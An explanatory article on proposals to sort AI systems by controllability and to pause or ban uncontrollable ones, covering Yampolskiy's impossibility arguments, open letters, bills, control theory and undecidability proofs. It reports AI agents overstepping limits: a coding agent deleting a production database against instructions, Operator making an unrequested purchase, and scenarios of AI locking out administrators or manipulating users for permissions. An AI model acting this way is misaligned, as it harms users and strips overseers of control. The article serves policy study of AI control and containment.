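# Sorting AI systems by whether they can be controlled, and pausing or banning the risky types

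## What do these proposals ask for?

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems by whether people can control them, and to halt or ban work on the uncontrollable ones while leaving the rest lawful. A system counts as controllable if a stated person or body can direct, correct and stop it, under stated conditions and with a stated degree of reliability. It counts as uncontrollable if nobody has the means to secure such control. Supporters of the proposals fear that an AI system will act outside human direction and that people will not readily regain control. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills against the most advanced systems in September 2026.

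The division of AI into controllable and uncontrollable systems comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that people will never be able to control machines more intelligent than themselves. He suggests that people categorise all AI this way and consider limited moratoriums, and even partial bans, on certain types of AI technology. These suggestions appear in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (February 2024).

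A moratorium, or pause, halts an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A partial ban prohibits only some types, capabilities or uses of AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier version of Yampolskiy's argument, cites a news report on American biologists' 1997 moratorium on cloning as its reference for moratoriums, and an article in favour of banning autonomous weapons as its reference for partial bans.

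### A sorting rule and a consequence

The publisher's sentence combines two ideas that Yampolskiy separates in his own writing. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a journal article that shares much of its wording with the announcement, he asks for "clear boundaries" between controllable and non-controllable systems as a task for future research. Two paragraphs later, he mentions moratoriums and partial bans as options that nobody should rule out. He does not say there that the bans should apply to the systems classed as non-controllable.

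The proposal sorts AI systems into classes and sets a consequence for each class. Someone could accept the sorting rule but reject the prohibition. A hospital buying software has good reason to ask whether its staff can stop the program when it goes wrong, and a government could make sellers answer that question without banning anything. Uncontrollable systems also aren't always dangerous. For example, nobody can reliably steer a cheap story generator away from bad plots, but bad plots do little harm.

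The reverse position is just as coherent. Someone may want to ban autonomous weapons, even ones that a commander can direct and recall at any moment, because they object to machines choosing whom to kill.

Going from sorting systems to banning some of them requires a further premise, that lack of control over a sufficiently capable system is too dangerous to tolerate whatever the system's benefits. Yampolskiy holds this view outright, writing that where the possible harm is existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety." A reader who thinks partial control is quite valuable will find the sorting useful but the ban excessive.

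Proposals also need a rule for systems that nobody has managed to classify. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher describes Yampolskiy as warning against developing AI without proof that people can control it. That rule would forbid any system whose controllability is in doubt, whereas the opposite rule would require a regulator to show that a system is uncontrollable before acting. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody has published a proof of control for highly capable systems, the choice between these rules may decide more cases than where the line between controllable and uncontrollable systems is drawn.

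Sources differ on how much AI development he wants stopped. Courthouse News, in *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*, reported that he wants researchers, companies and governments to stop developing AI altogether. His university's account, *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence could harm humanity*, gives a narrower version, in which he advocates that developers of superintelligent systems slow down or suspend work until they can assure safety and establish controls. The narrower version fits the 2022 article better, since he recommends there that researchers look into collections of powerful but specialised systems as an alternative to one all-powerful machine. But the same article contains the remark that if a system "is not algorithmic, like a neural network, by definition you do not control it". Taken literally, that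 would extend a partial ban to nearly all current AI, including programs that read X-rays, because nearly all of it uses neural networks.

### The vocabulary

Most of the proposals draw the line between permitted and restricted AI by how general and capable a system is. Narrow AI, which engineers build for one task or a small family of tasks, is at the low end. Yampolskiy's example is a tic-tac-toe program that does not learn. Engineers can verify it at the source-code level, and he calls it "in every sense fully controllable". He thinks narrow systems in general can be made safe because they face a finite space of choices, so people could in principle find and counteract every bad one.

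Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does most kinds of cognitive work about as well as people. For example, one program could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software as well as the staff who do those jobs now. Definitions differ on how many kinds of work count as "most" and which people the system is compared with.

A superintelligence goes beyond that and exceeds people across most or all cognitive domains. It would outdo the best mathematicians, military planners and negotiators at their own work and at nearly everything else. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

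Two other terms are independent of this scale. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools. For example, an agent told to arrange a trip might compare flights, fill in the forms and pay. A program that only answers questions about flights is not an agent, even if it uses the same underlying model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but no longer is, so a law that names "frontier models" covers different systems each year.

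Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A cluster of chips that performs 10^18 operations a second takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^25 operations. Regulators like this measure because they can calculate it before anyone has tested the finished model. But compute is an input to training, and it doesn't directly show whether people can stop the resulting model.

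Yampolskiy's article covers the two ends of the scale and little between them. He analyzes only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves the average and easy cases to later work. The systems a regulator would have to sort, such as a general-purpose model working as an agent inside a bank, lie somewhere in the middle.

### How this differs from ordinary regulation and from a halt to all AI

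The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example of regulation by tiers of risk. It bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, if the companies involved meet duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight, and it places light duties or none on most other systems. A risk-tier law can therefore include bans, as a controllability rule does, but the criteria differ. Under risk tiers, regulators look mainly at what people use a system for and how much harm it could do there, and human oversight is one of several conditions for selling it. A controllability rule instead forbids selling, or even building, a system that fails its requirement for control, even if the system is meant for a harmless use.

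Few of the public calls have sought the other extreme, a halt to all AI work. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, comes nearer to it. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws meeting a list of conditions, with no fixed end date. Those laws would have to provide for, among other things, federal review of AI products before release, measures against job losses and protection of consumers' electricity bills. The bill covers any site that serves to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with certain kinds of high-density power supply or liquid cooling. Because it applies to data centres rather than to types of AI system, it would delay a new centre for cancer screening as long as one for superintelligence,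 while existing centres could go on training any system.

### The calls of 2023 and 2025

Two public statements from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, have done the most to make these ideas familiar. One of them, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter stated that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. It eventually gathered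 more than 31,000 signatures.

No pause followed. When the six months ran out, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which signatories gave their views on what should happen next. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in 2025.

The letter drew a simple line, perhaps too simple. It included no measure of "more powerful", though the institute soon suggested using training compute. It also tied the line to GPT-4, a model released that month, and a limit there would by now catch a great many ordinary commercial products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at the time that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected instead that six months was far too short and that the pause should have no end date.

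The October 2025 call, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, dropped both the time limit and the comparison with an existing model. It asks governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and it has "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The institute's page of open letters has since shown 134,015 signatures.

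Neither condition comes with a test, since nobody is responsible for declaring that a scientific consensus exists and no percentage of public support is set as the threshold for buy-in. The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement and summarised it in a press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. This is some evidence of unease, but the poll comes from an organisation campaigning for the prohibition, and a question about waiting for safety does not show what respondents would give up in order to wait.

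The signatories also differ in how they describe their demand. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed, says in Hardin's release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. By the definition above it is a moratorium, since it halts an activity until certain conditions hold. But Russell has a point, because its practical effect depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled, which nobody has established. If researchers can learn to control it, the statement works like a strict licensing rule that developers will one day satisfy. If Yampolskiy is right that no controllable design exists, scientists who understood the matter would never reach the required consensus, and the moratorium would be permanent.

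### What opponents object to

One economic objection is that a prohibition might deprive society of medicines, scientific results and productivity that the forbidden systems would have produced. Supporters mostly answer that the benefits people want can come from tools that stay under control, and Hardin presents the 2025 statement as a call for such tools in health, energy and education. Yampolskiy is more open about the loss and hopes to "trade some general capability for improved safety and security". The size of that loss depends on whether specialised systems can do the valuable work or much of it needs the generality that the ban would rule out.

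Others doubt that anyone could enforce a ban. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that banning AI is unlikely to stop it, because totalitarian regimes and corporations will be tempted to loosen controls to get ahead of their rivals. Bill Gates made a milder version of this point in 2023, when he declined to sign the pause letter and said that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the problem. According to the findings in the Senate bill, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would back a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, favours trying to slow down on similar terms. To address the enforcement problem, the bill would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

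The remaining objection is that nobody can define the categories precisely enough to write them into law. The institute's own texts give this some support, because their definitions differ. The introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin defines superintelligence by "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone on three-quarters of these tasks would be banned under Hardin's wording but allowed under the Statement's. Yampolskiy's preferred alternative, narrow systems, raises a different problem. He notes that although these systems are more controllable individually, they "in combination may act as an AGI", so an inspector who approved each one separately could miss a combination that the law forbids.

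These objections conflict, so it is hard for a legislator to meet them all. A narrow prohibition preserves more of the benefits than a broad one, but it needs finer definitions that inspectors can apply. An inspector can easily check from outside a building whether it uses twenty megawatts. But the sorting rule depends on whether the people inside can stop what they are running, which is much harder to establish.

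## What does it mean to call an AI system controllable?

"Control" can mean several different relationships between a person and a machine, so a legislator who wants to require it has to choose among them. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. The passenger decides what happens and when, but is not protected from giving a careless order. Yampolskiy puts voice assistants such as Siri in this class. Under implicit control, the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder. The passenger is less likely to cause a pile-up but no longer chooses when to stop.

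Under aligned control, the car's software infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives on to the next rest stop. If the passenger does want a toilet, this is better than what they literally asked for. But if they have smelled smoke, they are stuck in a moving car because the software acted on its guess about why they spoke instead of on their words.

Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order. The car stops at a gym because the system calculates that a workout would do the passenger good. The passenger may well end up healthier, but they have given up the decision. Yampolskiy says the AI is in control in this case, so it is odd to list it as a kind of human control. The four cases work better as a scale of how much judgement people hand over.

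He concludes from them that no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people may give contradictory or malicious orders if they stay in charge, and they lose control if they hand over the decisions. This only follows if safety means that nothing ever goes wrong. A car could use implicit control in normal driving and still have a handle that cuts the motor, much as automatic trains have emergency brakes. A passenger could misuse the handle, but regulators accept that sort of risk in trains.

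### The definition in control engineering

Control engineers have an exact definition of controllability. It applies to a system whose condition at any moment is a list of n numbers, the state variables, which engineers write together as x. In the simplest case the state changes according to the equation

x' = Ax + Bu

where x' is the rate of change of x, and u stands for the inputs that the controller chooses. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and the matrix B describes how the inputs push it. The system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, used an equivalent definition. In his version, a system is controllable if no rewriting of the variables splits off a group that neither the inputs nor the other variables affect.

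To check this, an engineer puts the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on through A^(n-1)B side by side in one matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent directions among the columns. The system is controllable exactly when the rank is n. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly, and the columns of AB are the directions in which the system's own motion carries that push. Powers of A above n-1 add no new directions.

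A trolley on a straight, frictionless track passes the rank test. Its state variables are position and velocity, and the input is a push that changes the velocity. The matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), because velocity changes position and only a push changes velocity. B is the column (0, 1), and multiplying it by A gives AB = (1, 0). B and AB point in different directions, so the matrix they form has rank 2 and the trolley is controllable. The engineer can't change the position directly but can reach any position by changing the velocity.

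An electrical network that Kalman used as an example fails the rank test. One voltage source feeds an inductor and a capacitor, and the state variables are the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor. With all component values set to one, both variables decay at the same rate and respond equally to the source. A then has the rows (-1, 0) and (0, -1), B is (1, 1) and AB is (-1, -1). B and AB lie on one line, so the rank is 1, and controlling two variables requires a rank of 2. The engineer can raise or lower flux and charge together, but no voltage can affect the difference between them, which decays on its own. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, gives a physical explanation for a similar circuit. If its two branches respond at the same speed, a single input can't steer the capacitor's voltage and the inductor's current independently.

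A system can pass the yes-or-no test for controllability and still be impractical to control. If the capacitor is a tenth of a percent smaller, the two rates of decay differ slightly, the rank rises to 2 and the network counts as controllable. But to get from zero to a flux of 1 and a charge of 0 within one unit of time, the engineer would have to drive the charge past a thousand units along the way, which would destroy most real components.

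Failing the controllability test can also be harmless. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* calls a system stabilizable if every part that the inputs can't reach settles down by itself. Kalman's network is stabilizable because the difference between flux and charge dies away whatever the engineer does. Two broomsticks of equal length balanced upright on one cart are not stabilizable. The cart pushes both sticks alike, so if one leans slightly more than the other, the difference grows until a stick falls.

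### Why the engineers' test does not carry over

The test requires the matrices A and B, and nobody can write them down for a language model that works as an agent. Although the developer knows every number inside the model, the system that people want to steer also includes the websites the agent visits, the people it writes to and the programs it starts, and nobody has a complete list of state variables for all of that. Control theorists have found similar conditions for some systems that the simple equation doesn't describe, but those conditions also require known equations.

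Even for ordinary machines, the theorem assumes a lot. According to Dahleh and colleagues, the controller must be free to choose any input, the model of the system must be accurate, and the starting state must be known. According to the lecture notes *Control Theory*, the theorem implies that a car with no limits on its inputs can reach any reachable state in as short a time as the driver likes. Frazzoli (2011), in *Feedback Stabilization*, lists the same assumptions and concludes that the controller needs feedback, meaning that it must keep measuring the system and adjusting its inputs in response.

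An AI company satisfies none of these assumptions. Its controller is an organisation made up of monitoring staff who may be asleep, a manager with the authority to suspend a product, and a sales department that would rather keep it running. Even if the rank condition guarantees that a suitable input exists, these people may still fail to find it, agree on it and apply it in time.

Some control engineers see less of a gap between their field and the control of AI. Yampolskiy quotes one, Chong, who told colleagues that the task is "controlling controllers" and is not all that different in principle from textbook problems. He has a point about feedback, because people can't correct behaviour they don't monitor. Kalman also proved that an engineer who knows only how a system's outputs respond to its inputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable (meaning that it affects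 the outputs). That should worry anyone who judges a system only from outside. But these lessons about method don't give a regulator a number to compute.

### Degrees of losing control

Policy writers have mostly defined loss of control rather than controllability. In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed these definitions and found none that a policymaker could act on. The definitions differ on how capable a system must be before people can lose control of it. Some require a superintelligence, while Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". They also differ on whether people could regain control.

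Two definitions of losing control, negotiated by many experts and officials, differ in what they cover. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition covers only systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both to a real case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. Read literally, the European definition covers this case, since the user failed to direct the agent reliably. The report's definition doesn't, because people easily regained control. A regulator using the broader definition would raise alarms every week, while one using the narrower definition might wait until it was too late to act.

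Other industries' definitions of loss of control did not help. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean that someone has misplaced a radioactive source.

So Stix and colleagues built their own taxonomy from published scenarios. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then placed these by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gave them three classes:

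- Deviation covers events that do limited harm and are easy to stop. Besides the deleted database, their example is OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without asking when its user had only told it to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline.
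- Strict loss of control covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the bounded class and four into the strict class. Because none fell below the line, they conclude that deviation should not count as loss of control.

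That conclusion is weaker than it looks. People who write AI catastrophe scenarios choose dramatic ones, so the lack of small events in this literature is little evidence of where control ends. The researchers also used the same damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an event that does little harm but that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that their boundaries are inexact and that economic damage is an imperfect measure.

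The taxonomy is also hard to use for a ban, because it classifies events by the harm they did, and a legislator has to classify systems before they do any. The same model might delete a test database or shut down a port, depending on which passwords it has.

### Whose control, where and for how long?

Stix and colleagues recommend that policymakers look at where people deploy a system, which resources it can reach and what it may do with them, because researchers don't yet agree on which abilities make a system dangerous. For example, a shop could let an AI model read customers' orders but not issue refunds. If the shop later lets it issue refunds, the model is the same, but its mistakes can now cost the shop money before anyone notices.

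Control therefore depends on both the environment and the controller. Yampolskiy remarks that if a random user is allowed to control an AI, "you are not controlling it." A bank, for example, has little control over its AI assistant if a customer can talk the assistant into anything.

A person who can stop a system may still act too late. The Operator user could have closed the program after the purchase, but the money had already been spent. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can also be a "creeping problem" over longer periods, in which nobody can identify the moment when it happened. A company might hand over its purchasing, then its accounts, then its hiring. Years later, it could still switch the system off, but it would have to close because no employee remembers how to do the work.

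A ban needs a cut-off along these gradations, and legislators often set limits on continuous quantities. Drink-driving laws set one for alcohol in the blood, even though a driver just below it is still impaired. A comparable rule for AI might require that the nurse on duty be able to halt a hospital's drug-ordering agent within ten seconds in at least 9,999 of 10,000 attempts. If nurses across a country had to halt such agents 50,000 times a year, agents that only just met the rule would fail to stop within ten seconds about five times a year.

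A legislator may accept that for drug orders, since a pharmacist can still catch mistakes. But for a system that could kill millions of people, even one failure would be too many, so the cut-off has to depend on what the system could do as well as on how often it obeys. The drink-driving comparison is also limited, because police have a breathalyser and no comparable instrument exists for measuring control.

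### Alignment, reliability, containment and the off switch

Unlike alignment, which is about what a system aims at, controllability is about what people can do if they dislike the result. Yampolskiy quotes a formal definition by Worley in which a system is aligned with a person over a set of choices if, whenever the person rates one choice at least as highly as another, the system does too. This definition doesn't require that the person be able to instruct or stop the system. The car that drives its passenger to the gym may be perfectly aligned with the passenger's deeper preferences and still be out of their control. Conversely, a fraudster may have full control of software that is aligned with nobody else's interests.

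In practice, limiting what an AI system can do and designing it not to want to do harm support each other. Yampolskiy calls the first capability control, which uses restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires, and the second motivational control. He reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence. But a well-meaning system also needs limits on what it can do. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, systems would sometimes cause damage through malfunctions.

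A reliable system consistently does what its makers intended, but that doesn't make it controllable. An unguided rocket can be extremely reliable, yet nobody can call it back after launch. Conversely, an engineer with a working emergency stop has a prototype robot well under control even if it drops half of what it picks up.

Containment limits what a system can reach. A laboratory could contain even a program that ignores all instructions by keeping it on a computer with no network connection. This works only as long as the barrier holds. If someone carries a copy out on a memory stick, the laboratory has no other way to restrain it.

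The ability to switch a system off is only one part of control. Someone who can stop a system but not correct it must either accept its faults or lose its services. That choice is bearable with a music recommender but terrible with software that balances a power grid. Officials who ask whether a system has an off switch should therefore also ask what would happen in the first hour after a shutdown.

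### Four test cases

A modern chess program beats every human player, yet its user controls it completely in the sense that matters here, because they choose the position, limit the thinking time and can close the program at will. The user can't predict the program's moves and will probably lose if they overrule them. So control doesn't require the controller to be more intelligent than the system or to understand each decision. However, a chess program is much easier to control because it can act only on a chessboard.

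A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. It can be a few pages of code, far simpler than the chess program, and an expert can understand every line. But once it has spread, its author has no list of the infected machines and often no way to send it a command, and their owners have to remove it machine by machine. A rule based on whether a system can be stopped would cover the worm, but one based on intelligence would not. A worm that does little damage is also the case missing from the chart in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, because it is hard to interrupt but not severe.

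An open-weight model's developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Anyone with a copy can instruct, retrain or delete it, and may control it better than a customer controls a model that runs on a company's servers. Publication takes the developer from full control to almost none, because it can do none of these things to other people's copies. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that this defeats any attempt to control all advanced AI at once, because someone can remove a program's safety features and spread altered copies that cannot be recalled.

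Whether an open-weight model counts as controllable depends on who must be able to control it. Nearly every open-weight model would meet a requirement that operators be able to stop their own copies. But if the law required the developer to be able to stop all copies, every widely downloaded open-weight model would fail, including small ones that only correct spelling. A legislator who writes only that a model must be "controllable" leaves a court to choose between these requirements.

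The last case is a very capable system that only answers questions. It has no tools and can't send a message or move money, so anyone can stop it by closing the window. Yampolskiy reports a belief that the best solution to the control problem is something like this, an ideal adviser that doesn't need exactly worded orders. Such a system has an advantage over an agent, because a person decides whether to act on each answer.

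That person's ability to refuse is a better safeguard when they can judge the answer. An engineer who asks for a bridge design can have colleagues check the calculations. A minister who asks for an economic plan that no economist can follow must either trust the system or do without it, and after a few successful plans they will probably trust it. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more resources and permissions. And a customer could remove the human check by connecting the system to a program that carries out its answers, which would turn it into an agent even though its weights stayed the same.

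## Can it be proved that some AI cannot be controlled?

Yampolskiy claims to have proved that superintelligence cannot be controlled, and other computer scientists have published theorems that seem to support him. The theorems are correct, but they prove that no test for safety can be perfect, not that control is impossible.

The word "impossible" causes some of the trouble. Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that people use it both for things a mathematician has proved impossible from stated axioms and for things they can't see any way to do. Yampolskiy quotes this remark and sets out to show impossibility in the mathematical sense.

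He starts with the worst case, self-improving superintelligence, because anyone who solved it could also handle easier ones, such as the tic-tac-toe program that he calls fully controllable. That is true, but even a flawless proof that self-improving superintelligence can't be controlled wouldn't show that easier systems can't be. It would leave open, for example, whether a bank can control the AI agent it uses today.

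### The order to disobey

To show that direct orders can't give complete control, Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has followed the order. He compares this to the sentence "This sentence is false". In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version of the argument published by Daily Philosophy, he concludes that "full safe explicit control over AI is impossible".

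The contradiction is real but harmless. A well-trained soldier, or anyone else who takes orders in ordinary language, has the same problem. If a factory robot answers the order "Disobey!" with "invalid command", its operator loses nothing, because the order didn't describe anything the operator wanted. The operator can still direct, correct and stop the robot.

In the opposite arrangement, the AI makes the decisions. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligent adviser must have values superior to people's own, since an adviser with the same values "would not be very useful". It would therefore, he says, have to force its values on people or replace them with others who shared those values. But an adviser with the same values can still be useful because it knows more, as a doctor does when both doctor and patient want the patient to live. Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for the cases between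 direct orders and full delegation.

### Prediction, explanation and verification

Yampolskiy's proof that people can't predict a superintelligence is short. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves, which would make them as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

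This proof has a gap. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a person with a copy could run it on a second computer and read off its decisions without being smart. Control also doesn't require complete prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may still make statistical predictions that are better than chance. A lift has a brake that grips the rails when the car falls too fast, and the brake's designer didn't have to foresee why the cable would snap. However, the designer did know that the lift could only fall, whereas a superintelligence might do harm in ways that nobody has imagined. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a list of dangerous actions.

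The claim about explanation is similar. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such arguments, defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions both completely accurately and comprehensibly. Yampolskiy argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have far more, so no human could fully understand those minds. But people control complicated machines by understanding the few facts that matter for the task. The staff of a large data centre can erase any disk in it, even though none of them could know everything stored there.

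He also relies on a theorem by the cybernetics researchers Conant and Ashby, who showed that the best and simplest regulator of a system has to be a model of that system. He infers that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the theorem covers only the best and simplest regulators, and a less effective or more complex one may be good enough.

Yampolskiy collects warnings about verification from software engineers and logicians. A proof may contain an unnoticed mistake, or it may be correct but prove the wrong thing because the specification didn't capture what people wanted. These warnings are fair, but they apply equally to aircraft software, which regulators approve anyway.

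### From "no guarantee" to "uncontrollable"

Together, these premises support the modest conclusion that nobody can be completely certain of controlling a superintelligence. When Yampolskiy introduces his proof, he similarly says that people can't have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". By the end of the article, he makes the much stronger claim that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. That claim depends on his view that partial safety doesn't count when human survival is at stake, a view he assumes but doesn't prove.

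Small risks add up, which gives the assumption some appeal, but the total can differ greatly between systems that all fall short of complete safety. If a system had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 63%. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the chance over a century would be only about 0.01%. And if the risk started at 1% and engineers halved it every year, the total would never exceed 2%, however long the system ran.

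Yampolskiy seems to accept this elsewhere in the article. He writes that a system that gives up some capability in return for control could "present only a limited degree of risk", and that people "can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". These remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim that partial safety is worthless.

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky describes two versions of what a proof of impossibility would need to show. The first is that an AI can't modify itself many times while keeping its goals stable and the total probability of failure low. The second is that programmers can't tie the AI's decisions to the results they want with a similarly low risk of failure. Yampolskiy's own proofs are about certainty rather than low risk, so they don't establish either claim.

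In a 2008 essay that Yampolskiy also quotes, Yudkowsky warned against declaring safe AI impossible. Such a claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, and a single working design would refute it. He compared it to past claims that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine. Still, he thought it likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time. Someone who agrees with him can support a moratorium without proof that safe AI is impossible.

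### The halting problem

The best mathematical support for the claim that some AI cannot be controlled comes from the halting problem, which Alan Turing settled in 1936. Every computer program either finishes or runs forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while a program that keeps adding one does not.

Other programs are harder to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A short program could go through the even numbers and act only when it finds an exception. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10^18, but a larger one might exist, so no one knows whether the program would ever act.

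Suppose someone claims to have written a program called Halts that settles all such questions. It reads the text of any program, together with any input, and always answers correctly whether that program would finish on that input. The following steps show that Halts can't exist:

1. Write a new program called Contrary, which takes the text of some program as its input.
2. Make Contrary use Halts to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input.
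3. If Halts answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If Halts answers no, Contrary stops.
4. Run Contrary on its own text. If Halts answers that Contrary will finish, Contrary runs forever. If Halts answers that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops.

Either way, Halts gives a wrong answer about Contrary, which contradicts the claim that it is always right. Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every instance of it correctly. People can still answer many instances. For example, anyone can see that the countdown from ten will finish.

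### A perfect detector of harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021). They treat a superintelligence as a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans and lets it act otherwise.

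Such a strategy needs a harm detector, a program called Harm that reads R and D and always correctly determines whether running R on D would harm people. To show that Harm can't exist, the researchers construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then harms people if T finishes. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T finishes on I, so applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T finishes, for any T and I. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so a perfect harm detector can't exist.

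The proof is correct, but it relies on a strict definition of containment. A strategy that blocked every action would keep people safe, but it would not meet the definition because it would also block harmless actions. Most people would be very happy with a strategy that wrongly blocked only one harmless action in a thousand, but that would not meet the definition either.

The researchers also need to extend their result from all programs to a single superintelligence. They assume that the machine can run any program, that the world can supply it with any input, and that it can harm people. Under these assumptions, nobody can predict for every situation whether the machine will do harm. But a laptop can also run any program, and its owner manages without a perfect predictor by restricting what the programs can access. The theorem doesn't settle whether people could maintain such restrictions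 on a system smarter than they are. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and that computability theory can't show whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

An example used by Alfonseca and colleagues shows how much people can learn about an undecidable problem. A "busy beaver" is a very simple machine that writes the most marks before stopping of any machine its size. No general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, even the five-state case was unsettled, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody could prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that case with a computer-checked proof. The six-state case is still open, and some of its machines raise problems that mathematicians have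 no idea how to solve. So mathematicians could find answers for particular machines even though the general question is undecidable, but a small increase in size made those answers much harder to find.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Rice generalised Turing's result to any property of what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No method can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

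The proof uses the same trick as HaltHarm. Suppose a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, and some program Q has it. We can write a program that silently runs T on I and, if T finishes, behaves exactly like Q. This program has the property if and only if T finishes, so a perfect test for the property would solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever without doing anything has the property instead, the same proof works with a Q that lacks it.

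Alfonseca and colleagues point out that "display superintelligence" is also such a property, so no method can recognise every superintelligent program. This is a smaller problem for a ban on superintelligence than it sounds. By the same theorem, no method can recognise every program that plays legal chess, yet people can usually tell whether a program they own does.

The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that a computer can easily check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. An inspector could also reject every program that contains an instruction to open a network connection. This rule would exclude some programs that would never run that instruction, but the inspector wouldn't have to predict what any program will do.

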